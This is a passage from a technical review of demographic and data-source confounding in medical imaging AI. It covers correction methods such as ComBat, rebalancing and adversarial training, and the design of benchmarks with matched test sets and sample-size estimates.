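Lotfinia and colleagues then trained 22 more encoders, some of them on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group. In the typical model, the racial gap in false alarms within hospitals averaged about 9 to 10 points, whether the encoder had ordinary training data, balanced training data or no training at all. The encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The labelled images used to train the final classifiers could still be a cause, because the researchers did not vary them. The test labels may also reflect the doctors'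 biases, as in the 2021 study.

They sensibly recommend examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether new thresholds would close the gaps without harming anyone.

### Sex and age in skin lesions

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, selected 35,884 lesions from the ISIC archive and built training sets with different proportions of men and women or of younger and older patients. They trained networks on these sets to distinguish malignant from benign lesions and tested them on balanced data.

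The sex gap mostly depended on the training mix. Adding men to the training data improved results for men, even when women were still the majority. The age gap did not depend on the mix, since networks always did best on younger patients. One possible reason is that older people have more kinds of benign growth that resemble cancer, so balancing the number of patients in each age group would not make the task equally hard across ages.

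Training data with an unequal mix of men and women doesn't always create an accuracy gap. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study by Sies and colleagues in which a commercial skin cancer network, trained mostly on men, had no significant gap in accuracy between the sexes on a balanced test.

These experiments controlled for sex and age but not source. If the archive's older patients came more often from a particular clinic, part of the age gap could come from that clinic's cameras or choice of lesions. The patterns did change on outside data from Brazil (smartphone photographs) and Italy (dermatoscopic images). Lotfinia and colleagues also found that errors on ISIC 2019 differed by age for all eight of their skin models, but they did not separate the images from Vienna, Queensland, Barcelona and New York.

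For skin tone, they found no significant gap in their own models, but they had only 689 test images of the two darkest skin types. They also reanalysed published results for three models on the Diverse Dermatology Images set. The model with the largest AUC gap between skin tones (0.15) had almost no gap in error rates, because it missed nearly every cancer in both skin-tone groups. It was trained on HAM10000, and the published comparisons imply that it classified only about 6% of malignant lesions and 1% of benign ones as malignant.

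### Mammography, CT and ultrasound

The evidence here is much more limited. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed Yala and colleagues' study of a model that predicts breast cancer within five years from mammograms taken at Emory University. At one threshold, false alarm rates differed by 1.8 points between two racial groups, slightly more than chance would explain. The 6.1-point gap in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the smaller group had only 301 cancer cases. Predicting future cancer is also a different task from finding an existing tumour.

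In a reanalysis of models that detect pancreatic cancer on abdominal CT, the standard model's AUC differed by 0.01 between men and women and by 0.015 between age groups, with no clear evidence that either difference was real. The smallest age group had 75 cases, and the comparison did not include race. Neither result is much evidence about lung nodules on chest CT. The public breast ultrasound datasets do not record race, so they cannot be used to compare accuracy between racial groups.

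### Which gaps persist

| Gap | Within one source | After matching or balancing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race, "no finding" underdiagnosis | Present in Boston, small at Stanford | Mostly disappears |
| Race, missed effusions | Present at both hospitals | Remains |
| Race, false alarms for chest findings | Common at both hospitals | Remains in most models within view and age bands |
| Race, AUC for chest findings | None significant, though moderate gaps could go unnoticed | None significant, with even less power |
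| Sex, false alarms for chest findings | Common in four of five datasets | Remains in most models within view and age bands |
| Age, chest X-ray errors and AUC | Common | Not tested with equal disease severity |
| Insurance, chest X-ray errors | Common | Mostly disappears within age bands |
| Sex, skin lesions | Not tested | Shrinks or disappears when the training data are balanced |
| Age, skin lesions | Not tested | Remains when the training data are balanced |

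None of these chest X-ray studies had radiologists relabel the test images to one standard, so doctors' mistakes could be hiding or creating gaps in any of the chest X-ray rows. The racial comparisons within hospitals all come from Boston and Stanford, where hospitals may image patients and write reports in similar ways.

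## Whether confounded data can be corrected afterwards

Most researchers work with images that someone else collected, so they try to remove the effect of source computationally. They can alter the images, choose which ones to train on, change the training objective, start from a different pretrained network or edit the features a trained network produces. All of these methods require some way to distinguish source differences from signs of disease, which confounded data may not provide.

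### Making the images look alike

Resizing every image to the same dimensions removes image size as a cue, but the noise can still differ depending on the original size. Shrinking an image fourfold in each direction averages 16 pixels into one, which cuts random noise to a quarter, while shrinking it twofold averages four pixels and cuts the noise to half. Two files with the same final size can therefore differ in graininess because they started at different sizes. This may partly explain why texture still predicted the label in the Saudi mammogram dataset after resizing.

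Researchers also standardise brightness, for instance by subtracting each image's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) describes a stronger method, histogram matching, which gives each image the same distribution of grey levels as a reference.

Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, applied histogram matching to mammograms from six manufacturers' machines. For each grey level p in an image, they calculated C(p), the share of breast pixels at or below that level. They then replaced p with the level q at which the reference's share, R(q), was closest:

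new level = the q that minimises |C(p) − R(q)|

If 30% of the breast pixels in an image have values of 1,000 or less, and 30% of those in the reference have values of 1,400 or less, then 1,000 becomes 1,400. The researchers left out the black background, which fills much of a mammogram and would distort these percentages.

Matching reportedly improved accuracy across several network designs. But the cross-validation used pooled images, 73% of which came from one manufacturer's machines, and three of the six manufacturers accounted for only seven patients in total. The improvement therefore doesn't show how a model would do on an unfamiliar machine.

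Histogram matching assumes that grey levels differ only because of the equipment. Dense breast tissue looks bright on a mammogram, so a hospital whose patients have denser breasts should have brighter images, and matching would remove some of that real difference. It also remaps each grey level without regard to neighbouring pixels, so it does little to correct blur or the pattern of the noise.

Visible cues are easier to remove. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues trained a network on images with the breast erased, leaving only the printed labels for side and view. The network had an AUC of 0.691 for cancer on mammograms from St. Louis, because images without these labels were about twice as likely to show cancer. The researchers then deleted everything outside the breast before training their other models. Deleting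 the background doesn't remove cues inside the tissue, and masking or cropping chest X-rays had little effect on race recognition in the Boston data.

### How batch correction can erase a disease

Statistical batch correction works on measurements rather than pixels, such as the volume of a brain region or the features that a network computes. The best-known method, ComBat, comes from genetics, where laboratories process samples in batches. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, give its model of a measurement Y:

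Y = f(X) + γ + δε

X is the patient's recorded characteristics, such as age, and f(X) is the value they predict. The hospital shifts the measurement by γ and stretches the random variation ε by δ. ComBat estimates these quantities for each hospital, then calculates:

corrected Y = (Y − f(X) − γ) / δ + f(X)

If ComBat's covariates don't include the diagnosis, it can remove part of the effect of disease as if it were an effect of the hospital. Suppose a disease raises some measurement by 10 units, and 90% of patients at hospital A have it but only 10% at hospital B. Even with identical machines, A's average is 8 units higher. Giving both hospitals the same average removes those 8 units. If the hospitals are equally large, the difference between the averages of all ill and all healthy patients falls from 10 units to 3.6. If everyone at A were ill and everyone at B healthy, that difference would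 fall to zero.

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this with brain MRI and intensive care records in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024). They selected patients so that the source was either strongly linked to the outcome or unrelated to it. When the outcome was sex, for example, women made up 95% of one dataset and 5% of the other. The table compares uncorrected data with data corrected by a version of ComBat that did not receive the outcome.

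| Prediction | Linked, uncorrected | Linked, ComBat | Unrelated, uncorrected | Unrelated, ComBat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, AUC | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dementia or mild impairment, AUC | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis, AUC | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Age, average error in years | 6.2 | 15.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Some of the drop in the linked data may be desirable, because the test patients had the same link between source and outcome as the training patients, so the uncorrected models could score higher by recognising the source. But that can't explain the result for sex, where the corrected AUC is far below the 0.92 that a model reached without that link. In the age experiment, each dataset covered a different age range, and after correction the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone.

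ComBat can preserve the effect of disease if its covariates include the diagnosis, but then it needs each new patient's diagnosis to correct that patient's data. Many published studies take it from the test labels, which leaks the answer. Nieto and colleagues instead correct each test case once for every possible diagnosis and train another model to combine the resulting predictions. In simulated data where only the site predicted the label, this lowered balanced accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to chance.

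Their method also raised the AUC for sepsis deaths from 0.77 to 0.86 in the linked data, but this improvement is hard to interpret. Nearly all the patients at each hospital had the same outcome, and the correction uses the hospital's identity, so the model may have learned the outcome from the hospital. In the unrelated data, the method had an AUC of 0.71, slightly below the uncorrected model.

Including the diagnosis in the correction also makes later statistical results look more certain than they are. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* considers 120 samples from two groups, divided 10 to 50 in one batch and 50 to 10 in the other. By its formula, these samples provide only as much information about the group difference as 67 evenly divided ones, but an ordinary test on the corrected data treats them as 120. In a reanalysis of an experiment comparing a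 drug with its generic version, 2,011 genes appeared to differ after correction with ComBat, compared with 11 when the statistical test itself accounted for the batches.

Bridgeford and colleagues point out that when one hospital scans young people and another scans older people, ComBat also assumes that each hospital's age trend continues at ages the hospital didn't scan. If the trend is wrong, the corrected data can differ more between hospitals than the originals did. Their alternative estimates the correction only from patients with similar characteristics at both hospitals. It produces no correction if there are too few of them, as would happen in a dataset that combines children from Guangzhou with adults from the United States.

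### ComBat on the features of a network

Modern models often start from features computed by a large pretrained network, and ComBat works inconsistently on these. In *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026), it lowered the test AUC from 0.81 to 0.72. The researchers suggest that the features were already insensitive to which hospital a scan came from. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not the drop in AUC. ComBat more likely removed useful information, or applied corrections estimated from the training patients that didn't suit the test patients.

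Results from other modalities also vary. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that correction made the site harder to recognise in functional brain scans but left diagnosis prediction practically unchanged. For microscope slides, *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) found that correction often improved results on one dataset but almost consistently worsened them on another. In *Mitigating MRI Domain Shift in Sex Classification* (2025), ComBat helped a model that had failed completely on a second dataset reach modest accuracy.

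*ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) recommends ComBAT for fairly large groups with a similar balance of sexes and overlapping ages. Source and patient group are least confounded in such datasets.

### Balancing the training data

Another approach equalises disease rates between sources without altering the images. Compton and colleagues kept all the images from the hospital with the higher disease rate and discarded images without the disease from the other hospital until the rates matched. For effusion in CheXpert and PadChest, this would keep all of PadChest's roughly 6,000 effusion images but only about 8,900 of its 94,000 others.

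The table shows how often, across the 108 comparisons, a model trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy than a model trained on data from one.

| Training set | Plain pooling | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All available images | 43% | 27% |
| Cut to the size of the single-hospital set | 51% | 16% |

Balancing clearly helped on average, especially when the number of images was held constant. In 33 of the 47 comparisons where plain pooling did harm, the balanced model beat the single-hospital one. But in 26 of the 61 comparisons where plain pooling helped, balancing gave a worse result, probably because it discarded so much data. Balancing helped most where the two hospitals' disease rates differed most.

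Some of the benefit may come from a higher disease rate in training rather than from addressing the hospital shortcut. Discarding negative images raises the overall rate, from about 29% to 40% in the effusion example. A network with a 50% cut-off then classifies more images as positive, which improves accuracy for ill patients, often the group with the lowest accuracy. Compton and colleagues could have checked this by raising the disease rate equally at both hospitals while keeping the two rates different.

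Balancing can also fail for a theoretical reason, which they take from earlier work by Puli and colleagues. Suppose a network can use only how white the lung looks, on a scale from 1 to 3, and the two hospitals' machines differ:

| | Healthy | Ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital B | 1 | 2 |

Equal disease rates across hospitals remove the link between hospital and disease in the dataset as a whole, but not necessarily among images that look alike. Even if half the patients at each hospital are ill, an image with a whiteness of 2 is either a healthy patient from A or an ill one from B. A network can get every image right if it recognises the hospital. Otherwise it can only guess at these images, and if it gives them all the same diagnosis, it will be wrong for everyone in one of the two groups.

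Compton and colleagues found some support for this. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the atelectasis networks' features predicted the hospital less accurately than those of the other networks (93% compared with 99%). But this evidence comes from only one label, whose images may differ in other ways.

Tsue and colleagues used mammograms from St. Louis, where 0.9% of screening examinations showed cancer, and from a British dataset, in which about 30% did. To balance the two sources in training, they sampled cancers equally from each, and did the same for examinations without cancer.

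| Training | AUC, US | AUC, UK | AUC, pooled | AUC for source, from the model's features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.872 |
| Balanced | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.692 |

The pooled score fell while both separate scores rose, as should happen if a model stops using the source. The improvement in the American score is uncertain because the test set had only 102 cancers. The balanced model's features also still partly revealed the source.

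They then removed diagnostic examinations. Doctors order these when they suspect a problem, and in St. Louis their cancer rate was about ten times that of screening examinations. This discarded three quarters of the American cancers in the training data, yet the AUC on American screening examinations rose again, to 0.882. The increase is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that removing so many cancers hurt performance.

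### Changing the training objective

Instead of discarding images, researchers can penalise a network for keeping information about the source. In adversarial training, one classifier predicts the disease from the network's features and another predicts the confounder. Müller and Berens write the objective as:

L = L(disease) − λL(confounder)

Each term on the right is a classifier's prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts the confounder's classifier to reduce its error, while adjusting the rest of the network to increase that error by changing the features. If this works, the features predict the disease but not the confounder.

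Feature disentanglement instead divides the features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and penalises any dependence between them:

L = ½[L(disease from z₁) + L(confounder from z₂)] + λD(z₁, z₂)

D can be the distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are independent, or their mutual information, which another network estimates during training. Müller and Berens also tried the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the distributions of the two parts. That is an odd choice, because two identical sets of features are completely dependent but have the same distribution, so they would incur practically no penalty.

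They tested these methods on handwritten digits and on two medical tasks. One was detecting effusion in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the confounder. The other was detecting drusen, small deposits beneath the retina, on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina with light. The confounder in this task was an artificial filter that imitated acquisition noise. Disease and confounder matched in 95% of training images. The researchers then tested the networks on balanced data and on data with the link reversed. The table gives AUCs as percentages. Its last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recognise sex from the features meant for effusion (chance is 50%).

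| Method | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, reversed | Sex from effusion features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 | 85 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 | 67 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 97 | 93 | 69 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 95 | 88 | 76 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 | 54 |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 | 52 |
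| Maximum mean discrepancy | 74 | 49 | 94 | 82 | 82 |

Rebalancing here means showing the network the rare combinations more often, without discarding any images. It accounts for nearly all the improvement on effusion. Adding distance correlation raised the reversed score by one point, but scores varied by four or five points between training runs. Adding it made a bigger difference for drusen, but there the confounder was an artificial filter. Training on CheXpert took two minutes with rebalancing, three with rebalancing and distance correlation, and 52 with mutual information.

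On its own, the distance correlation penalty hardly helped with effusion, perhaps because it conflicts with the task. If sex and effusion match in 95% of training images, features that describe both correctly must be strongly dependent, so the penalty discourages correct features. Rebalancing removes this conflict, but mutual information worked without rebalancing, so the conflict can't be the whole explanation.

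All these methods also need a label for the confounder, and the benchmark had only one confounder, with two values. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut when training suppresses the known one. Sex in CheXpert is a much simpler confounder than hospital, because hospitals differ in many ways at once.

### Choosing the pretrained network

Most medical models start from a network trained on other images, often ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, compared this with RadImageNet, which contains CT, MRI and ultrasound images but no X-rays. They organised possible confounders into a taxonomy:

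| Level | Type | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | Demographic | Age, sex, race |
| Patient | Anatomical | Body-mass index, skin colour, breast density |
| Environment | External | Chest tubes, pacemakers, rulers, text tags |
| Environment | Imaging | Noise, motion, acquisition parameters, scanner make |

Distinguishing demographic from anatomical confounders is useful because a demographic attribute is often a proxy for a physical one. In dermatoscopy, a difference between ethnic groups may be a difference in skin colour, which researchers can measure and vary directly. A change of hospital can involve all four types of confounder.

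Juodelyte and colleagues added a text tag, slight smoothing or faint noise to images with a lung mass from ChestX-ray14 and the CT collection LIDC-IDRI. They varied the share of positive training images with the artefact from 0% to 100%. In the hardest test, every negative image had the artefact instead. They also tested sex as a confounder for atelectasis on X-rays.

ImageNet and RadImageNet networks scored about equally on ordinary test images. On the reversed CT test, strengthening the link with the tag lowered the AUC from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet networks and to 0.22 for RadImageNet networks. With smoothing as the confounder, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet. With sex as the confounder, RadImageNet's advantage averaged 0.12. In X-rays, both kinds of network relied about equally on added noise.

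With an AUC of 0.22, RadImageNet is less robust than the researchers claim. It relied less on most of the planted cues, but it still used them. The choice of pretraining can therefore reduce the damage, but good scores on ordinary test images don't show which network is safer. The training sets were small, at 248 X-rays and 500 CT slices for the lung mass tasks.

### Erasing the source from finished features

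Some methods remove source information by editing a trained model's features. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI*, tested four of them on 4,167 brain scans from 17 public datasets. MRI is outside the modalities covered in this report, and the main task was to recognise the type of MRI scan, the only content label available in every dataset, rather than a disease.

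One study compared eight ways of turning a scan into features, seven of which used frozen networks. For each, a simple classifier was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth. Within a dataset, the classifiers recognised the scan type with a balanced accuracy of 84% to 97%. On a new dataset, accuracy fell to between 44% and 55% for six of the eight, and to 69% and 72% for the other two.

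INLP and LEACE remove the directions in feature space that identify the dataset. CORAL gives the datasets' features the same averages and correlations, and the fourth method is adversarial training. Some of these methods were very effective at removing information about the source. For example, a classifier using the networks' features identified the correct dataset 84% to 95% of the time before LEACE and 3% to 26% of the time afterwards, where chance is 6%. However, none of the 32 combinations of method and features significantly improved accuracy on new datasets, and seven significantly lowered it.

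Luu and Tuchinov attribute this to how the features represent scan type. Suppose two types of scan differ along a horizontal line in one dataset and along a vertical line in another. Subtracting each dataset's average moves the datasets on top of each other but doesn't make the lines parallel, and it did not help in their tests. The directions that distinguish the datasets also contain information about scan type, so erasing them loses some of it. LEACE lowered recognition of scan type within the training datasets by 14 to 24 points, whereas removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 1 to 5 points.

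The network that was best at identifying which dataset an image came from was also best at recognising scan type on new datasets. As in the phantom study, source information in the features need not harm a model, so a low source-recognition score is a poor target by itself.

Correction did help in one case, predicting sex from simple image statistics. Subtracting each dataset's average raised balanced accuracy from 51% to 61%, and CORAL raised it to 65%. The datasets seem to have differed partly by a simple shift in those statistics. These results all come from simple classifiers on frozen features, and retraining the networks might have worked better.

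### The missing combinations

Rebalancing gives more weight to the few images that break the link between source and disease. If every diseased image comes from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B, no such images exist, and matching the hospitals' disease rates by discarding images would remove all the images from one hospital.

The adversarial objective fails in a similar way. When source and diagnosis match in every image, the two classifiers have the same task. If they perform equally well, the objective becomes (1 − λ) × L(disease). The network then learns both the source and the disease if λ is below 1, and training pushes it to erase both if λ is above 1, so no value of λ separates them. With ComBat, the analyst similarly has to either treat the whole difference as a hospital effect or preserve all of it as disease.

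The same limit applies to patient groups. If all of group 2's patients are at B, removing B's signature also removes whatever distinguishes group 2. No correction can supply the missing combinations of source, group and diagnosis.

Nieto and colleagues suggest estimating machine effects from phantoms or from volunteers scanned at every site. This requires new scans and would not correct differences in how hospitals select or label their patients.

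## How to build a benchmark that separates the two effects

To separate source effects from demographic effects, a benchmark needs every combination of source, patient group and diagnosis from the start, but few have them. Most benchmarks that span several imaging modalities use datasets chosen for variety, often one per modality.

### What existing multi-modality benchmarks can show

*MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) shrank 18 sets of biomedical images to 28 pixels a side and gave each a fixed training and test split. *MEDFAIR* (2022) introduced a common protocol for measuring gaps between patient groups in several modalities. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured such gaps in 20 foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data).

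Three newer benchmarks have narrower purposes. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that adjust themselves to unlabelled images from a new hospital. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairHAI, which tests how well models share cases with doctors. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HIDFairBench, which tests models on increasingly small patient groups.

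The table lists the datasets that five of these benchmarks use in the five modalities. An arrow separates the training source from the test source.

| Benchmark | Chest X-ray | CT | Ultrasound | Mammography | Dermatoscopy | Patient groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedMNIST v2 | ChestX-ray14, Guangzhou children | LiTS, LIDC-IDRI, two others | BUSI | None | HAM10000 | None |
| FairMedFM | CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, Montgomery | KiTS 2023, 3D-IRCADb | TUSC | None | HAM10000 | Sex, age, race and others, depending on the dataset |
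| Test-time adaptation | Shenzhen → Montgomery | LiTS → 3D-IRCADb | TN3K → DDTI | None | ISIC 2017 → PH² | None |
| FairHAI | CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR | None | None | CMMD | HAM10000 | One characteristic per dataset |
| HIDFairBench | None | None | None | CMMD | HAM10000 | Sex and age for HAM10000, age for CMMD |

These benchmarks work well for comparing methods. If two networks get different scores on the same BUSI test images, the hospital and the patients can't be the reason. The benchmarks are much less useful for explaining why scores differ between datasets, modalities or patient groups.

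A benchmark can also have more datasets than sources. Four of the MedMNIST datasets come from the same 201 abdominal CT scans. Three contain slices in different directions and one contains 3D blocks. The ultrasound benchmark by Riedenauer and colleagues has 19 source datasets, but one collection of children's heart videos supplies 89% of its normal images.

Patient information is even patchier. Following MEDFAIR, Zhang and colleagues reduced each patient characteristic to two groups, comparing men with women in CheXpert and white with non-white patients in MIMIC-CXR. Both datasets record sex and race, so FairHAI could have compared the racial gap at the two hospitals, but it doesn't.

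The splits don't always keep related images together. Yang, Shi and colleagues say they split datasets by patient where no official split existed, but they describe DermaMNIST as split by image, and some lesions have images on both sides of the split. Masroor and colleagues used 80% of HAM10000 for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and do not mention keeping images of the same lesion together.

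### When modality, source and patients change together

With one dataset per modality, the difference between two scores has at least four parts:

score difference = modality effect + source effect + patient effect + task effect

A difference in scores between two MedMNIST datasets combines the effects of imaging modality and data source. Switching from breast ultrasound to dermatoscopy also changes the source of the images from Cairo to Vienna and Queensland, and the number of diagnostic classes from two to seven. The type of test can change too. The test set for bowel tissue comes from a different clinical centre than the training images, so its score measures external performance, while the breast ultrasound score measures internal performance.

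A reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the FairHAI results. Zhang and colleagues report that their method's AUC, averaged over different amounts of doctor involvement, is 97.6% on HAM10000 and 92.9% on CMMD. Subtracting a penalty for gaps between patient groups lowers these scores to 97.2% and 89.7%, so the penalty is about 0.4 points in dermatoscopy and 3.2 in mammography.

The larger penalty in mammography doesn't mean that AI is less fair there, because HAM10000 compares men with women, while CMMD compares younger with older women. The simulated doctors also differ. They are set to be 98% accurate for everyone in HAM10000, but in CMMD they are 92% accurate for women up to 55 and 98% accurate for older women. This assumption could explain some of the larger penalty.

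Testing at a second hospital doesn't separate the two effects if everything else changes too. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, models outline an organ or lesion, and the Dice score measures how well the outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 to 1. One adaptation method raised the score by about 0.35 in ultrasound and 0.12 in CT. The ultrasound test moved from a collection with many probes to one with a single device, while the CT test moved from several institutions to 20 patients in France. The larger gain in ultrasound may reflect a larger difference between the two ultrasound collections rather than anything about ultrasound itself.

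Jin and colleagues found that different foundation models tended to have similar gaps between patient groups on the same dataset. This suggests that the dataset or the task matters more than the choice of model. The finding doesn't show whether the gaps come from the dataset's composition or from a real difference in how the disease looks. Separating the two would require data from other sources with the same groups and task.

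Comparing modalities directly requires images of the same patients from each one. Mammography and ultrasound could be compared on women who had both examinations at the same hospitals, with one biopsy result for each lump. Chest X-ray and CT could be compared similarly for lung disease. Dermatoscopy shares no diagnostic task with the other four, so its raw score can't be compared with theirs. Researchers can still measure source effects and demographic effects within each modality.

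### A construction procedure

No published source describes this whole procedure. The last column shows which steps a source recommends or has used. Steps marked "Inference" are proposals that follow from the evidence on confounding.

| Step | What to do | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State the contrast | Name the groups, disease, measure and threshold before seeing results | Toufah and colleagues fixed their limit in advance; the rest is inference |
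| 2. Choose the sources | Use at least two per modality, each with every group, with and without the disease | Inference from the need for overlap |
| 3. Record the origin | Keep the device, settings, selection rule and labelling rule for every image | CLAIM asks for device and settings; keeping all four per image is inference |
| 4. Relabel | Have the same readers apply one rule to images from every source | Inference |
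| 5. Remove duplicates | Search within and between sources | Raumanns and colleagues did this for exact copies |
| 6. Split by patient | Keep all images of a patient on one side | CLAIM |
| 7. Run source-only controls | Try to predict the label from non-diagnostic information before training | Toufah and colleagues |
| 8. Assemble the test sets | Fix the mix of sources, groups and diagnoses | Raumanns and colleagues did this for sex and age; adding source is inference |

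A useful contrast is more specific than "Is the model fair?" For example, a benchmark could measure how much a model's sensitivity for effusion differs between Black and white patients X-rayed at the same hospital, at a threshold chosen on validation data. The curator then knows which groups every hospital must supply.

Two sources are enough to check whether a gap appears in more than one place, but they provide only one difference, so they can't show how much hospitals vary in general. Four or more sources are much better. Each should be a separate institution with its own patients. Two releases from one archive count as one source, even if they have different names and labels.

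The selection rule should state which patients the hospital examined, which of them entered the collection and why the others didn't. "Women with a breast lump" is incomplete if the hospital included only those who had a biopsy.

Readers who relabel the images shouldn't know the hospital, the original label or the patient's recorded group. They need to see images originally labelled healthy as well as diseased, because missed cases are among those labelled healthy. Ideally, they would relabel every image in the matched test set. If that costs too much, they can relabel a random sample from each combination of source, group and original label, which at least shows where the labelling rules differ. Reading an image can't replace a biopsy, so for cancer the common rule should specify which tissue result or length of follow-up counts.

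Cleaning can change a dataset's composition. Raumanns and colleagues began with 70,843 skin images that had the patient's age and removed 861 exact copies. They then excluded extra images of the same patient, which left 35,884. This removed 53% of the benign images but only 17% of the malignant ones, so the malignant share rose from 12% to 20%. Curators should therefore count the patients in each group after cleaning. Raumanns and colleagues found copies by comparing MD5 hashes, which are fingerprints of a file's exact contents, so their method would miss a resized copy.

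Toufah and colleagues also advise researchers to report the scores of their source-only controls, state the mix of sub-collections, and treat record order as a possible source of label leakage. In a benchmark with several sources, it also makes sense to run the controls separately within each source, since a balanced mix of hospitals can hide an imbalance between two machines at one of them. Another useful check is whether the same information predicts the patient's group, because a department or image size that predicts race can distort a racial comparison even if it doesn't predict disease.

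To assemble the test sets, Raumanns and colleagues used linear programming, which finds the best solution under a set of limits. For this purpose, let x(s, d, g) be the number of patients to take from source s with diagnosis d and group g, and N(s, d, g) the number available. The program maximises the total of all x, subject to:

0 ≤ x(s, d, g) ≤ N(s, d, g), plus the required proportions

Suppose one hospital has 300 ill and 2,000 healthy women, and 500 ill and 1,000 healthy men. A benchmark with equal numbers in all four groups can include at most 300 patients per group, or 1,200 in total, because there are only 300 ill women. A benchmark with equal numbers of women and men and a 20% disease rate in both can include up to 250 ill and 1,000 healthy patients of each sex, or 2,500 in total. The second benchmark has more healthy patients (2,000 versus 600) but fewer ill ones (500 versus 600),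 so it is better for estimating specificity and slightly worse for estimating sensitivity.

### Three test sets

One test set can't answer every question, because a realistic mix of patients and a balanced one are different things.

| Test set | How to assemble it | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | Take consecutive patients at each source, with the real disease rates and group sizes | How well would the model work in the care patients receive now? |
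| Matched | Take equal numbers from every combination of source, diagnosis and group | Does the model work equally well for each group at the same source? |
| Leave-one-source-out | Train on all sources but one and test on the one left out, for each in turn | How well would the model work at a hospital it has not seen? |

If a gap in the natural set disappears in the matched set, the groups' different hospitals or disease rates probably explain it. If the gap remains, it needs another explanation, such as differences in disease severity or X-ray view within a hospital. Curators can match on these too, but each extra variable leaves fewer patients. Matching on severity also changes what the comparison measures if one group arrives later, with more severe disease, because it has trouble getting care.

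Researchers should apply one threshold, fixed before the test, to every patient in the matched set. They should also report the AUC within each source, which shows whether a gap comes from the threshold or from how the model ranks patients.

In the leave-one-source-out test, no data from the excluded hospital can be used for training, tuning or choosing the threshold. The model has fewer training images than one trained on every source, which could lower its score. A fair comparison is with a model trained on the same number of images drawn from all the sources.

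The number of hospitals limits this test more than the number of patients does. Suppose a model's sensitivities at four left-out hospitals are 85%, 80%, 72% and 68%. The average is 76%, but the 95% confidence interval for the average over similar hospitals runs from about 64% to 88%. More patients at the same four hospitals would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals.

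### How many patients each cell needs

The usual formula for estimating a proportion p to within d, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, n = 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 patients with the disease. Four sources and four patient groups make 16 cells, so one modality needs 16 × 246 = 3,936 diseased patients. Estimating a specificity of 0.80 with the same margin requires another 3,936 healthy patients.

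This is enough for each cell by itself, but the benchmark is meant to compare cells. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two cells' variances, so the margin of error grows by a factor of √2. The table assumes a sensitivity of 0.80 everywhere.

| What to estimate | Margin with 246 per cell | Patients per cell for a 5-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity in one cell | ±5.0 points | 246 |
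| Gap between two groups at one source | ±7.1 points | 492 |
| Difference between that gap at two sources | ±10.0 points | 984 |
| Average gap over four sources | ±3.5 points | 123 |

A benchmark with 246 patients per cell can therefore measure the average gap within sources quite well, but it provides little evidence about whether the gap is larger at one hospital than at another. A sample that gives a 5-point margin of error is too small to detect a 5-point gap reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 75% at one hospital, researchers need about 1,090 diseased patients in each group.

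Public datasets are far smaller. Of the four breast ultrasound collections described earlier, only the Brazilian one has enough patients with malignant lesions to fill even one cell. The Canadian screening programme's 149 examinations with cancer are also too few. HIDFairBench divides HAM10000 into up to eight groups by sex and age. Its test set should contain about 144 malignant images, an average of 18 per group, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for sensitivity. Large differences between the best and worst groups would appear even if the model worked equally well for all of them.

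Toufah and colleagues found the same problem in the Saudi mammograms. The dataset contains 60 suspicious breasts, so a test set made from a quarter of the data would include about 15. They estimated that such a test could detect only AUC differences above roughly 0.15, although their planned comparison was meant to detect a difference of 0.02.

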